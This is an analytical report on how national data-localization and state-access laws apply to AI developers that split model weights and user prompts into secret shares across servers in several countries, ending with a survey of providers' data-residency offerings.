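Vietnam's National Assembly passed a new *Law on Cybersecurity* (2025) on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 July 2026. The law applies to both Vietnamese organisations and foreign organisations in Vietnam. It keeps the old law's data-localization duty and its requirement that foreign providers open an office in the country, according to MLex's *Vietnam passes revised cybersecurity law, retains data localization rules* (2025).

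Vietnam's law requires storage within the country of personal data, data on users' relationships, and data that users generate, according to Conventus Law. Users generate prompts, so the law probably covers every prompt, including a question about photosynthesis that Russia's personal data rule would not cover. But a developer could comply by keeping a database of prompts in Hanoi while leaving all its weight shares abroad. The details could change, because the decree that listed the data was valid only until 30 June 2026 and its replacement was still a draft when Conventus wrote.

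Indonesia's Regulation 71 of 2019 requires only public operators to process and store personal data in the country, according to Baker McKenzie (2023). These include parties that government institutions appoint, so a private company running a ministry's chatbot might fall under the rule. Other private companies can process personal data abroad if the authorities can still supervise them and enforce the law. The firm's *Data localization and regulation of non-personal data* adds that sector rules, for example in finance, may still require processing in Indonesia.

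Indonesia requires private operators to give the authorities access to their "electronic systems and data", according to *Indonesia’s Data Localization Regulation* (2025) from ITIF, a Washington think tank that campaigns against localization. For a developer, that could mean handing over users' prompts or letting an inspector into the servers that hold the weight shares. A developer with servers abroad can refuse and lose the Indonesian market, but the police could seize servers in Jakarta.

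Kazakhstan amended its data protection law in June 2026. Baker McKenzie (2026) and Morgan Lewis' *Republic of Kazakhstan Data Protection Law* (2026) describe registers of data breaches and of companies that handle personal data, with extra duties for large companies. Neither summary includes a new duty to process data at home. The amendments treat a facial template, and any derivatives "that can be reconstructed to their original form", as identifiers. A full set of shares of a facial template would fit this description well.

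### How many measures there are

The best count is still by Del Giovane and colleagues, who found 96 explicit requirements to store or process data at home in early 2023 and four more in draft. An earlier OECD count was 92 for 2021, so the total was growing slowly. Of the 96, about 32% apply across the whole economy, 16% to finance, 14% to the public sector and 11% to telecoms.

The measures that cover processing are harder to count, but there are about 77. Roughly 75 are in the strictest category, which bans transfers and holds more than two-thirds of the measures. That figure is calculated from separate percentages for OECD members and other countries. The other two, in Australia and New Brunswick, allow transfers under certain conditions.

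For a developer with weight shares abroad, the count of 77 is probably too high. The strictest category includes an article of China's Cybersecurity Law that requires storage in the country but doesn't mention processing. It also includes Indonesia's Regulation 71, which the OECD paper describes as requiring that all data be managed, processed and stored in Indonesia, although Baker McKenzie says this duty applies only to public operators. Australia's health records law explicitly covers processing and carries prison terms, but it is in a milder category because it has exceptions. A developer who relied on the categories would wrongly worry more about a private chatbot in Jakarta than about the hospital tool in Brisbane.

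There seems to be no newer count using the same definition. DCO (2026), a March 2026 report by the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, still relied on the 2023 figures. The American trade report gives some idea of the trend since then. Geist found 12 country headings on data localization in the 2025 edition, and about 50% more references to cloud and localization rules in the 2026 edition, which names more than 30 countries. But that list includes Norway and Switzerland, which only restrict transfers, and Japan, which subsidises domestic companies that build AI data centres. It also reflects what American companies complained about that year.

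### Who has loosened and who has tightened

Governments had withdrawn three of the measures on the OECD's list by early 2023. Indonesia's 2019 regulation relaxed an earlier rule that had covered more operators, according to the Asia Society, and the UAE introduced its exceptions in 2021. El Salvador used to require on-site storage of credit histories, but after trade talks with the United States it changed its law in 2025 to allow cloud storage. Geist expects Washington to use this change as a template elsewhere.

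Washington can now try to do this through several trade agreements. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Impact of Reciprocal Trade Agreements Examined in Annual Trade Barrier Report* (2026) lists nine signed deals, including ones with Indonesia, Ecuador, Bangladesh and El Salvador, and announced frameworks with the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, among others. The US trade office, USTR (2026), claims that the commitments in these deals are removing long-standing barriers, though it is judging its own work. Bangladesh, which had introduced a local storage requirement for some restricted data, amended its residency requirement on 5 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Activity Tracker*.

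Older trade agreements also limit localization. By 2022, 27 agreements among 32 countries had provisions against it, each with its own exceptions. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, for instance, forbids each country to require companies to use computing facilities in its territory in order to do business there.

Much of the recent tightening concerns governments' own data. Canada's proposal and Alberta's tender are examples, and Bolivia will require public bodies to store non-public data in the country by 2030. A government can write such terms into its contracts without passing a law for everyone else. In 2024, Kenya extended localization duties beyond government data to operators of critical information infrastructure, which in Kenya include cloud providers.

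Colombia uses a gentler method that could still bring weights into the country. Since June 2025, its public cloud tenders have given extra points to bidders with data centres in Colombia, alongside requirements that restrict sending data abroad. Even where those requirements allowed foreign servers, a developer that kept two of its three servers abroad could lose a contract to a competitor with all its servers in Bogotá.

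## Does a secret share of a prompt count as data that must stay in the country?

Like the other processing rules, Australia's ban on processing patients' records abroad requires a developer to put its servers in the country only if a share of a prompt legally counts as the prompt. In the three-server example, the server in Canada receives 20 and 30, two of the three shares of the prompt value 5. The developer can argue that these are random numbers and not the user's data, so a law about that data doesn't apply to the Canadian server.

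A regulator could reply that the prompt left the country in three parts, because 20, 30 and 56 together are the prompt and the device sent all three abroad. The servers there used them to work out an answer to what the user had typed.

Authorities in the EU and the United States have come closest to answering this question, but under laws that restrict where data may go without requiring computation to take place in the country.

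### Europe's conditions for splitting data

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets companies send personal data out of the EU under certain conditions. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an agreement on transfers to the United States, so companies needed other ways to protect data from foreign governments. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national regulators agree on how to apply the GDPR, described several in its Recommendations 01/2020. The final version (EDPB, 2021) includes a case that closely resembles a model running on shares.

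In this case, called Use Case 5, a company splits personal data so that no single part is enough to rebuild any of it. It sends the parts to independent processors in different countries and merges the results they return. The EDPB accepts this as effective protection if six conditions are met. The table applies them to servers in Canada, Germany and Japan, although in practice the conditions would matter only for Canada and Japan, which are outside the EU.

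| The EDPB's condition | Does the three-server model satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can interpret a part, or link it to a person, without further information | Yes, because 20 and 30 reveal nothing without 56 |
| Each part goes to a separate processor in a different jurisdiction | Yes, unless two of the servers are in the same country |
| Computing together reveals nothing new to any processor | Yes, because the servers mask the results they exchange |
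| The algorithm is secure against active adversaries | Not with PUMA or CrypTen, whose proofs assume that every server follows the protocol |
| Foreign authorities can't link a part to a person, even with other information they probably have | Depends on who sends the shares |
| There is no evidence that the authorities collaborate to get all the parts, and none can reach them all alone | Depends on who runs the servers |

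An active adversary breaks the protocol, for example by sending a neighbouring server 51 when it should send 50. This would corrupt the user's answer, and in some systems a cheating server can also learn something from how the others react. Protocols that withstand cheating need more computing and more messages, so a developer that wanted to rely on Use Case 5 would have to accept a slower model than the published speeds of PUMA and CrypTen suggest.

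Whether a share meets the condition about linking a part to a person depends on the information that arrives with it. In a related case, the EDPB warns that access times and device details can identify someone who uses an online service. If a phone in Lyon sends shares straight to Canada, the operator there also learns the phone's internet address and the time. Canada's authorities couldn't read the prompt, but they might work out who sent it. If a French bank collects its customers' prompts and sends the shares from its own machines, the operator can identify only the bank.

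The condition on governments requires only "no evidence" of collaboration, which is easier to show than that Canada and Japan would never cooperate. But the EDPB adds that no single country's authorities should have the power to access the data in all the jurisdictions. One American company running all three servers would probably fail this test because of the CLOUD Act. The condition also refers to all the parts, but with a threshold of two, a government needs the shares from only two servers, so a careful company would check every pair. A developer that has already worked out which servers each government can compel, to protect its weights, has done most of this work.

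Secret sharing also has an advantage over ordinary encryption. The EDPB tells companies to consider whether a government might store encrypted data until it has computers powerful enough to break the encryption, but makes an exception for methods that are provably secure against any amount of computing power. A single share meets that standard, but the encryption on the connections that carry the shares normally doesn't, so a government that recorded all three streams might eventually decrypt them.

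Data protection law still applies to the shares in Use Case 5, however. The EDPB calls them "pieces of personal data" and treats sending them abroad as a transfer that needs protection. Under the GDPR this is a small burden for the developer, since splitting the data makes the transfer acceptable. Under a law like Australia's, the same classification would bar the Brisbane company from sending the shares abroad, however well it protected them.

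### Services that read the prompt

An ordinary chatbot falls under the EDPB's Use Case 6, in which a cloud provider needs readable data to do its work. If authorities in the provider's country have excessive powers over the data in practice, the EDPB says it is "incapable of envisioning an effective technical measure" to protect the data. Encrypting the connection and the disks doesn't help if the provider holds the keys. The EDPB leaves open that new technology might let such services work without readable data, as private inference does. A European company could therefore have a legal reason to prefer a model that runs on shares, even though the developer's aim is to protect its weights.

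*The Technical Fix for International Data Transfers* (2023), an article hosted by the data-security company Immuta, argues that split processing doesn't easily make analysis abroad lawful, though it discusses the earlier draft of the Recommendations. The final version is also guidance, which a court could reject.

### The coded comments in *EDPS v SRB*

The Court of Justice came closer to the developer's argument in *EDPS v SRB*. After EU authorities wound up the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte. Each carried a random 33-character code in place of a name, and only the SRB could match codes to names. Some shareholders and creditors complained that nobody had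 told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the coded comments Deloitte received were personal data. A lower court annulled that decision, and on 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice set aside the lower court's judgment (CJEU, *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data*, 2025). But the judges rejected the EDPS's view that coded data are personal for everyone as long as somebody holds the key. They held that the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it couldn't undo the coding or identify the writers in another way, such as by cross-checking with other information.

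The operator in Canada seems to be in an even better position than Deloitte, which could read every comment. The operator can't read anything unless it gets 56 from Germany or Japan, so the question is whether it has a realistic way to do that. The CJEU pointed to its earlier *Breyer* case, in which internet addresses were personal data for a website operator because it had legal means of getting the identifying information from someone else. The court also repeated that a method of identifying someone doesn't count if it is illegal or would take disproportionate time, cost and labour.

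The operators' promises not to pool their shares therefore matter legally as well as technically, but they may not be enough. Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPBs Draft Guidelines* (2026) reports that the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymous data, issued on 7 July 2026, give less weight to a ban in a contract than to a ban in law. A developer would be in a stronger legal position if German and Japanese law forbade the operators there to give 56 to the Canadian operator.

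The bank or hospital that sends the shares can't rely on the developer's argument. In the SRB case, the comments remained personal data for the SRB, and the CJEU held that the SRB had to tell people who would receive their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. A French bank would likewise have to name the three operators in its privacy notice.

### Does sending a share abroad count as a transfer?

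A share could be personal data for the bank and random numbers for the operator, and lawyers disagree about what that means for transfers. Stalla-Bourdillon argues in *Between Nuance and Caution* (2025) that if the data are anonymous for the recipient, no restricted transfer takes place. If she is right, a bank in Paris could send shares to Canada without having to meet the conditions of Use Case 5, provided the operator couldn't identify anyone. She adds that the bank would probably still need contracts that impose security measures on the operator, and that its analysis should allow for what attackers abroad might know.

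The same article reports that, according to the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, a company can't treat data as anonymous in the recipient's hands if the recipient is its own processor. This would defeat the argument for most models, because the three operators, which run the model on someone else's instructions, would normally be processors. The EDPS made a similar point about Deloitte, but the Court of Justice didn't need to decide it.

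EDRi's *When data relate to us*, from a network of digital rights groups, goes further and says the judgment confirms that coded data are still personal data because re-identification is possible. That is hard to reconcile with the court's statement that such data aren't personal "in all cases and for every person". The EDPB's draft guidelines follow the court. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the same dataset can be personal for one party and anonymous for another under those guidelines.

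The rules may still change. The EDPB invited comments on the draft until 30 October 2026, and the law firm SKW Schwarz notes that talks on a wider reform of EU digital law have also touched on the definition of personal data. *EDPS v SRB* concerned readable comments without names, so it doesn't settle how EU law treats a single secret share. A developer also needs an answer that holds in several countries at once.

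### An American rule that covers encrypted data

The argument that unreadable data aren't data is weaker under American law. The Data Security Program, in force since April 2025, restricts access to Americans' sensitive data by China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. It doesn't require data to stay in the United States, so it doesn't affect servers in Canada, Germany and Japan unless companies or people tied to the six countries run them.

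The program applies to "bulk" data, meaning data on more than a set number of people. Section 202.206 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Bulk U.S. sensitive personal data* (2025) includes such data "regardless of whether the data is anonymized, pseudonymized, de-identified, or encrypted". The definition doesn't mention secret shares. But an encrypted file without its key is as useless to its holder as a lone share, so a developer would struggle to explain why the encrypted file counts and the share doesn't.

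The US Department of Justice's FAQ, *Data Security Program* (2025), gives the thresholds, which include 10,000 people for health or financial data, 1,000 for biometric data and 100 for genomic data, counted over twelve months. The rule covers companies based in the six countries, foreign companies at least 50% owned by those countries or by such companies, and foreigners who mainly live there.

Suppose an American hospital group uses the model for 40,000 patients a year, and one of the three operators is a Hong Kong company. Because the group uses that company's services, their contract is a "restricted transaction". It is lawful only if the group meets security requirements set by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, along with the program's other conditions. The Justice Department says these requirements allow access when techniques such as masking, encryption or privacy-enhancing technologies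 are effective enough. Secret sharing is a privacy-enhancing technology, so splitting the prompts could help make the contract lawful. But the department doesn't say so, and the group would be taking a risk if it relied on this without asking for an advisory opinion.

If the prompts include genetic test results for 100 or more patients, the rule bars the Hong Kong company altogether unless an exemption or a licence applies. Moving its server to Frankfurt wouldn't help, because the company would still be based in Hong Kong.

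The program discourages, and sometimes forbids, dividing the shares of Americans' sensitive prompts between an American and a Chinese company. That pairing would otherwise be a good one, because the two governments are unlikely to pool what they seize.

### Chinese, Russian and Indian definitions

The Chinese, Russian and Indian data laws define personal data broadly, and none of their definitions mentions secret sharing. The developer's argument looks weaker under their wording than it does in the EU.

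China's Personal Information Protection Law excludes anonymised information, which it defines as information that can't identify a person and can't be restored. Information that can't identify anyone *without additional information* is only de-identified, and the law still treats it as personal information. The shares 20 and 30 closely fit the definition of de-identified information, because the missing 56 is the additional information. The developer could argue that the shares are anonymised because the Canadian operator can't restore anything, and the definition doesn't specify who must be unable to do so. But the car guidelines, which require systems to let inspectors parse the content of outgoing data, suggest that Chinese regulators would look at the whole stream rather than one recipient's part.

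For most companies in China, losing this argument would only mean following the export procedures, but a ride-hailing platform could have to keep every server on the mainland. *Important data* are a separate problem because they are defined by the harm a leak could do. One leaked share harms nobody, which helps the developer, but the regulator could ask what would happen if all three operators leaked their shares.

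Russia's personal data law uses "depersonalisation" to mean making it impossible to tell whom data are about without additional information. The law lists depersonalisation as a way of processing personal data, which implies that the result is still covered. A 2013 Roskomnadzor order for state bodies listed splitting a dataset into parts and storing them separately as a method of depersonalisation. The order was about ordinary databases, where one table might hold names and another diagnoses, but a regulator could easily apply the same idea to shares of a prompt. The duty to record data in Russia first would then cover shares that a phone in Kazan sends straight to Germany.

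India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act defines personal data as data about an individual who is identifiable "by or in relation to" that data, and it has no exemption for anonymised data. The 2025 rules list encryption and masking among the ways to keep personal data secure, so encrypting data doesn't by itself take it outside the Act. A developer could still argue that a single share isn't data about anyone. The Data Protection Board has no members yet, so it hasn't ruled on this.

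### Laws that don't ask whether anyone is identifiable

Some localization laws aren't about personal data, so a developer can't avoid them by showing that a share identifies nobody. Hungary's rule covers the data of state and local bodies, and Canada's proposal covers government data. Either could cover a draft budget that contains no names. To avoid these rules, the developer would have to show that a share of the budget isn't the government's data, and neither *EDPS v SRB* nor the EDPB's guidelines help with that.

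Australia's health records law makes an exception to its ban for the System Operator when the information is neither personal nor identifying. That exception would be unnecessary if the ban didn't cover such information, so a court could conclude that the ban covers the Brisbane company's shares even if they identify nobody.

The purpose of a law may also guide a court. If the aim is to stop foreign governments from reading citizens' records, random shares abroad do little harm. If it is to give local authorities access or to attract data centres, a court has less reason to exempt the shares.

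Some cryptographers design systems on the assumption that secret shares can't cross the border. In *WW-FL*, Marx, Schneider and colleagues (2026) describe a way to train a model on data from many countries. They criticize a design in which the data would travel only as secret shares, because some people who are willing to share their data can't do so under regulations that keep it in their jurisdiction. They cite no ruling on whether such regulations cover shares, and as engineers they may have chosen the safer assumption. Their solution assigns each user to three servers in the user's own jurisdiction, run for example by the police, a court and a private company. Each group of servers also receives the model as secret shares, so a complete set of model shares ends up in one country.

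## What can the host government obtain once every share is inside?

A government with every share on its territory can probably get the weights if it decides to. But a legal right to demand data does not always give a government the practical ability to get it. In July 2017 Russia's security service, the FSB, ordered the messaging service Telegram to provide the means to decode certain users' messages. Russian law backed the order, but Telegram refused. The government fined it 800,000 roubles and blocked it from April 2018 to June 2020. Telegram says it splits the keys to its ordinary chats and keeps the parts in different jurisdictions, so that a government would need court orders from several countries. Even without a law about AI models, a government can send police into a data centre to copy the data on the machines.

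### What Chinese law lets the state demand

Article 7 of China's *National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. According to a summary by Du and Yu (2020), intelligence agencies may require any organisation to give "necessary support, assistance or cooperation". The duty isn't limited to particular types of data, so an agency could ask a server company in Shanghai for a customer's emails or for its weight shares, 12 and 58.

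Under the Cybersecurity Law, network operators must give technical support to police and state security agencies that are protecting national security or investigating crimes. Network operators include businesses that use any public or private network, and the latest amendment left their obligations unchanged, according to Mondaq. The three companies that run the servers would all be network operators.

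Chinese investigators could use the Counterespionage Law to obtain the weights indirectly. The law defines espionage to include illegally providing data related to national security (China Daily, *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2023). If investigators suspected that a foreign developer's model was passing Chinese secrets abroad, they could collect the servers holding the weight shares as evidence. The Counter-Terrorism Law of 2015 requires telecoms and internet companies to provide technical interfaces and decryption, which would be more useful for obtaining messages than weights.

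### Russia's and India's powers

A 2016 package of Russian laws required services that carry or process users' messages to store the content for up to six months and to give the FSB whatever it needs to decode them. A chatbot could count as such a service. Decoding a prompt split among three servers requires the shares, so the operators would have to hand over 20, 30 and 56. This duty doesn't cover weights, because they aren't messages, but the FSB's own statute entitles it to obtain, free of charge, any information it needs for its duties from any enterprise, whoever owns it.

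Section 69 of India's Information Technology Act lets the central and state governments order the interception or decryption of "any information" in a computer. Anyone in charge of the computer must give access to it and provide the information stored there, or face up to seven years in prison. The Act defines information to include computer programmes, software and databases, so a file of weight shares would almost certainly qualify.

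Rules from 2009 require an Indian company to decrypt only what it encrypted itself or holds the key to. An operator with 12 and 58 can't work out the weight, so it could truthfully say it has nothing to decrypt. But the government doesn't need it to decrypt anything, because it can order the companies to provide the shares their machines store and add them up itself.

| Law | Who must help | Could it reach weight shares? | Must the company keep the order secret? |
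|---|---|---|---|
| China: National Intelligence Law | Every organisation and citizen | Yes | Yes |
| China: Cybersecurity Law | Network operators | Yes, if officials link the model to national security or a crime | Not under this duty |
| China: Counterespionage Law | Every organisation and citizen | Yes, as evidence in an espionage case | Yes |
| China: Counter-Terrorism Law | Telecoms and internet companies | Probably not | Not under this duty |
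| Russia: storage and decoding of messages | Services that carry or process messages | No, only prompts and answers | Yes, as to the methods used |
| Russia: law on the FSB | Every enterprise | Yes, if the FSB needs them for its duties | Possibly, under state secrecy rules |
| India: section 69 | Anyone in charge of a computer | Yes | Yes |

None of these laws mentions AI models, and there seems to be no public case of a host government using one of them to obtain a foreign developer's weights. The secrecy duties might keep such a case hidden, even from the developer.

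### From an order to a working model

Suppose the three servers are in M and the threshold is two. M's government first has to find out who runs them. The developer might not publish the operators' names, but the government can learn them by ordering one operator to disclose the others, because each server passes its results to a neighbour. The company whose network connects the servers can also see them exchanging large amounts of data for every answer.

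The government then needs the files from two of the three companies, which it can get most easily with a written order. A police raid is less reliable, because a careful operator encrypts its disks and a machine loses the contents of its memory when unplugged. The police would have to copy the machine while it was running or make the operator unlock it.

Combining the files takes little work. If a model has a trillion weights and each share is eight bytes, one share of every weight takes up 8 terabytes. Servers A and B together hold three different shares of every weight, or 24 terabytes, which fit on a few ordinary hard disks. A ten-gigabit-per-second office connection would transfer them in a little over five hours. A computer then adds the three shares of each weight.

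The officials also need to know how the developer converted the weights from fractions to whole numbers and in what order the model uses them. Both are in the software that the operators run. The rounding doesn't make the government's copy worse than the public service, because the servers use the same rounded weights to answer everyone. To check the result, the officials can ask the rebuilt model a question and compare its answer with the public service's.

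The government would get a model that it could run and alter without the developer's knowledge. It wouldn't get the training data, the training software or the developer's next model. If the developer later updated the model in M, though, the government could issue the same orders again.

### What separate companies add

Splitting the shares among three companies in M protects the weights well against a dishonest employee. Suppose each company has a 2% chance in a given year of employing someone who steals its shares, and the three risks are independent. If one company held all the weights, the chance of losing them would be 2%. With three companies and a threshold of two, shares would have to be stolen from at least two companies, which has a chance of about 0.12%. With a threshold of three, the chance is 0.0008%. The thieves would also have to find each other and use shares from the same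 refresh period.

The same calculation applies to hackers as long as the companies don't share administrators, software or a building. If all three use the same program, one flaw in it could expose every share on the same day.

M's government can order the companies to hand over their shares, so it doesn't have to find a dishonest employee at each of the three. If there is a 5% chance that it decides to take the weights, and every company obeys, the chance of losing them is 5% whether there is one company or ten. If any two shares are enough to rebuild the weights, only two of the three companies have to obey.

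The separation might still slow down an official who acts without legal authority, since more people have to agree to an improper request and any of them could tell a lawyer or a journalist. It might also help in a country with strong courts. If the threshold is three, one company that persuades a judge to suspend the order against it keeps the weights safe while the case lasts. A developer that has to put every server in such a country therefore has some reason to choose a higher threshold, even though it is slower.

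### Apple's encryption keys in Guizhou

The closest precedent is Apple's 2018 move of the encryption keys for Chinese iCloud accounts to China. iCloud stores customers' emails, photos, contacts and phone backups. Apple encrypts these files but holds the keys to most of them. Before the move, it kept the keys to Chinese accounts in the United States, so Chinese police who wanted a customer's files had to go through the American legal system. Between mid-2013 and mid-2017 they made 176 requests and received no account content, according to Arab News' *Apple moves to store iCloud keys in China, raising human rights fears* (2018).

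China's Cybersecurity Law took effect in June 2017. Its storage rule doesn't mention encryption keys, but the New York Times' *Censorship, Surveillance and Profits* (2021) reports that in its talks with Chinese officials, Apple wanted to keep the keys in the United States and the officials wanted them in China. An early agreement deliberately left the question vague. Eight months after the law took effect, the keys were on their way to China, which surprised at least two Apple executives who had worked on the negotiations. The newspaper couldn't establish what had changed.

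In *Apple in China* (Cryptography Engineering, January 2018), the cryptographer Matthew Green asked whether Chinese police would accept having to call California whenever they wanted data. He also noted that with the keys abroad, Apple could wipe out every Chinese account at once. A government could object to a weight share abroad for similar reasons, since the developer could use it to stop the service.

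On 28 February 2018 Apple handed its mainland iCloud service to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD), a company owned by the government of Guizhou province. Apple said that Chinese law required the data to be stored in China and the service to have a Chinese operator, and that it had argued unsuccessfully against applying these laws to iCloud. It chose the new arrangement over closing the service, which it said would leave customers with less privacy and security. CNN (2018) reported that the new terms let Apple and GCBD share all user data with each other. In *When Profits Threaten Privacy* (2018), Amnesty International considered it all but inevitable that Apple would have to hand over decrypted data when a request complied with Chinese law.

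That July, GCBD moved the files to China Telecom's servers, according to MacRumors (2018). The province owned GCBD, which ran the service, and the Chinese state owned China Telecom, which supplied the servers.

In 2021 The New York Times reported, based on internal Apple documents and interviews with 17 current and former employees and four outside security experts, that GCBD's staff would have physical control of the servers while Apple's would mostly monitor them from abroad. The keys were in the same data centres as the files they unlocked. Apple normally keeps such keys in tamper-resistant devices made by the French company Thales, but two employees said China wouldn't approve them, so Apple built its own. Documents from early 2020 showed plans to base these on an older version of the iPhone's software and on cheap hardware designed for the Apple TV. Ross Anderson, a security researcher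 at Cambridge who reviewed the documents, was convinced that the Chinese would be able to break in.

Apple replied that it had never compromised the security of its users or their data, in China or anywhere else. It said that it alone controlled the keys, that some information in the documents was out of date, and that its Chinese data centres had its newest protections. The documents showed that Apple had made it easier for the Chinese government to access the data, but not that the government had done so.

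Chinese authorities now also obtain data through formal requests, which go to GCBD. In the three years after the law took effect, Apple reported providing account content in nine cases. Its more recent figures are much higher:

| | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests about accounts from mainland China | 468 | 441 |
| Requests that led to disclosure of content | 103 | 293 |
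| Requests challenged or rejected | 6 | 3 |

The figures come from Apple's transparency reports for 2024 and 2025, neither of which explains the increase. American authorities receive content in far more cases. In the second half of 2025 they got it in 7,845, or 47% of their requests, compared with 66% for mainland China. Apple challenged or rejected 18% of the American requests and fewer than 1% of the Chinese ones.

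Until 2018, a Chinese customer's files could not be decrypted without a key kept in the United States, just as a model cannot be reconstructed without a weight share kept in Canada. The written law required only that the files be stored in China, but the provider moved the key there too after negotiating with a government that could have closed the service. An AI developer could end up in the same position even if its lawyers find that M's law permits one server abroad.

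The comparison also has limits. Police ask for one customer's files at a time, and Apple says the keys in China open only Chinese customers' accounts. A developer can't limit its loss this way, because one successful order gives the government all the weights of the model in M, which are usually the same as those used everywhere else.

iCloud customers in China also have a protection that a developer can't copy. The current Apple's *iCloud operated by GCBD Terms and Conditions* offer end-to-end encryption for backups, photos and notes, which leaves the keys on the customers' own devices. This works because the servers only store the files. A model's servers have to calculate with the weights, so under a processing rule the developer can't keep a vital share outside M.

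### What might hold a government back

Courts and procedures restrain some governments more than others. In China the police can issue and carry out their own warrants without a judge, as Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School told Reuters when Apple moved the keys. In India a senior civil servant must normally approve an order under section 69 and give reasons in writing, and a committee of officials reviews it. The order must serve a listed purpose, such as defence, public order or the investigation of an offence. Helping Indian companies catch up in AI isn't on the list, so an operator could challenge a plainly commercial order, but one issued for defence would be much harder to dispute. An order normally lasts up to 60 days, which limits how long the police can read someone's messages but doesn't protect weights, because they can copy those in an afternoon. The committee can have unlawful copies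 destroyed, though nobody could be sure that none remained.

Apple's customers in China had some protection while a foreign company controlled their data. American law forbade Apple to give their files to Chinese police, and Apple challenged 42 requests on that ground in the three years before the Cybersecurity Law. Then GCBD became the legal owner of the data, which Apple believed shielded it from the American ban, according to a person who helped create the arrangement. A government that can decide who may operate servers can therefore remove this kind of protection. Even if it doesn't, a foreign company's staff in Mumbai can go to prison under Indian law for refusing to comply, whatever their head office tells them. The American ban also covers only customers' communications, so a developer would need another foreign law, such as an export control, to forbid an operator to hand over weights.

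A government that took a model could lose foreign investment, since other companies would hesitate to bring their own models into the country. This risk probably restrains India, where foreign developers have only recently begun to offer local inference, more than it restrains a government that already keeps most foreign models out. But the risk deters a government only if it expects the developer to find out. The developer's threat to leave may also be weak. Apple stayed in China when it earned about 55 billion dollars a year in the China region, a fifth of its revenue, and assembled nearly all its products there. A developer with less at stake could leave more easily, but M's government could order the operators, before they shut down, to keep their shares.

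Confidential computing offers the best technical protection. It uses hardware that keeps data encrypted while in use so that the machine's operator can't read it. If it works, ordering server A's operator to hand over 12 and 58 achieves nothing. The government would have to attack the chips themselves, but it would have unlimited physical access and no deadline. Apple's key devices relied on a similar idea, and the experts who reviewed the plans didn't trust them to withstand a state that controlled the building. Two Apple employees said that the Chinese government must approve any encryption technology Apple uses in China, so a government with similar power could refuse hardware it can't open.

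Splitting the weights becomes useful again, even with every server in M, if the three servers use chips from different manufacturers. The government then has to break into at least two kinds of hardware to rebuild the weights, and a flaw in one kind gives it only 12 and 58.

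## Where do AI developers put their weights when they serve such markets?

Developers put complete copies of the weights in these countries and protect them with encryption and access rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all offer some way to keep a customer's requests within a particular country or region, but none of them advertises a service that runs on weight shares. Some of them also refuse to serve certain markets. Meanwhile, the American government, which had mostly objected to other countries' localization laws, has begun to restrict where American chips are used and for whom.

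### What "residency" covers

Companies sell these arrangements as "residency", which can mean storage alone or both storage and computing. OpenAI's *Your data*, its documentation for businesses that build on its models, lists ten regions where customers can have their prompts and answers stored. OpenAI will also run the model within the chosen region for only three of them, the United States, the United Arab Emirates and Europe (the European Economic Area plus Switzerland). For the other seven (Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea), it may process the data elsewhere and hold them there temporarily.

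The storage-only version suits a rule about where data is stored. The bank in Pune could store its payment data in India and let OpenAI compute abroad, but the Reserve Bank would want the foreign copies deleted within a day. OpenAI normally keeps logs of prompts for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and a customer must get approval for settings that keep its content out of those logs before it can use a region outside the United States. Even then, some intermediate results may stay on the computing machines for up to 24 hours, which is all the time the Reserve Bank would allow.

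According to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025), the fuller version, which this report calls in-country inference, became available to ChatGPT's business, university and healthcare customers in the United States and Europe in January 2026. The Emirates followed in August. The guarantee covers only the work done on GPUs, the chips that run the model. Other steps, such as extracting the text from an uploaded PDF, may still happen abroad, according to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*.

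That could be a serious gap for a hospital in Abu Dhabi. The emirate's health standards call for cloud processing of patient data to stay inside the UAE, but when a doctor uploads a patient's file, the extraction may take place in another country. OpenAI's guarantee might therefore not satisfy the rule. It has still brought the weights into the country, because the GPU step needs them.

### Which models run where

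| Service | Where customers can confine the computing | Models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own service | United States | Most current models, including GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI's own service | Europe | Many, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra |
| OpenAI's own service | UAE | GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 |
| OpenAI's models on Amazon's servers | India | GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna |
| Microsoft's Azure cloud | The US, the EU or a single Azure region | Varies by region |

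India is in the table only because Amazon runs two of OpenAI's models there, as AWS announced in August. OpenAI's own service only stores data in the country. A developer's list of regions therefore doesn't include every place its weights are.

A list of residency regions also understates how widely the weights are spread because a model may also be deployed in regions outside the list. Microsoft lets customers choose to have their prompts processed in one region, anywhere in an American or European zone, or in any Azure region where the model is deployed. Customers who pick the last option give up control over where their prompts go, but the weights are in all those regions whichever option a customer picks, and each government there could try to get them.

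Anthropic and Google also let most requests be processed in other countries. OpenRouter's *In-Region Routing* explains that a request to a global endpoint, the default address for a model, can run anywhere that the company serving it operates. OpenRouter resells access to many developers' models and was advertising its own service for keeping requests in the United States or the EU, so it had a reason to stress the problem. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it offered customers of its own service US-only processing for 10% more. OpenAI charges the same premium for data residency on models released since 5 March 2026. A bank can therefore remove a legal risk at a small extra cost, but the developer takes on the risk to its weights.

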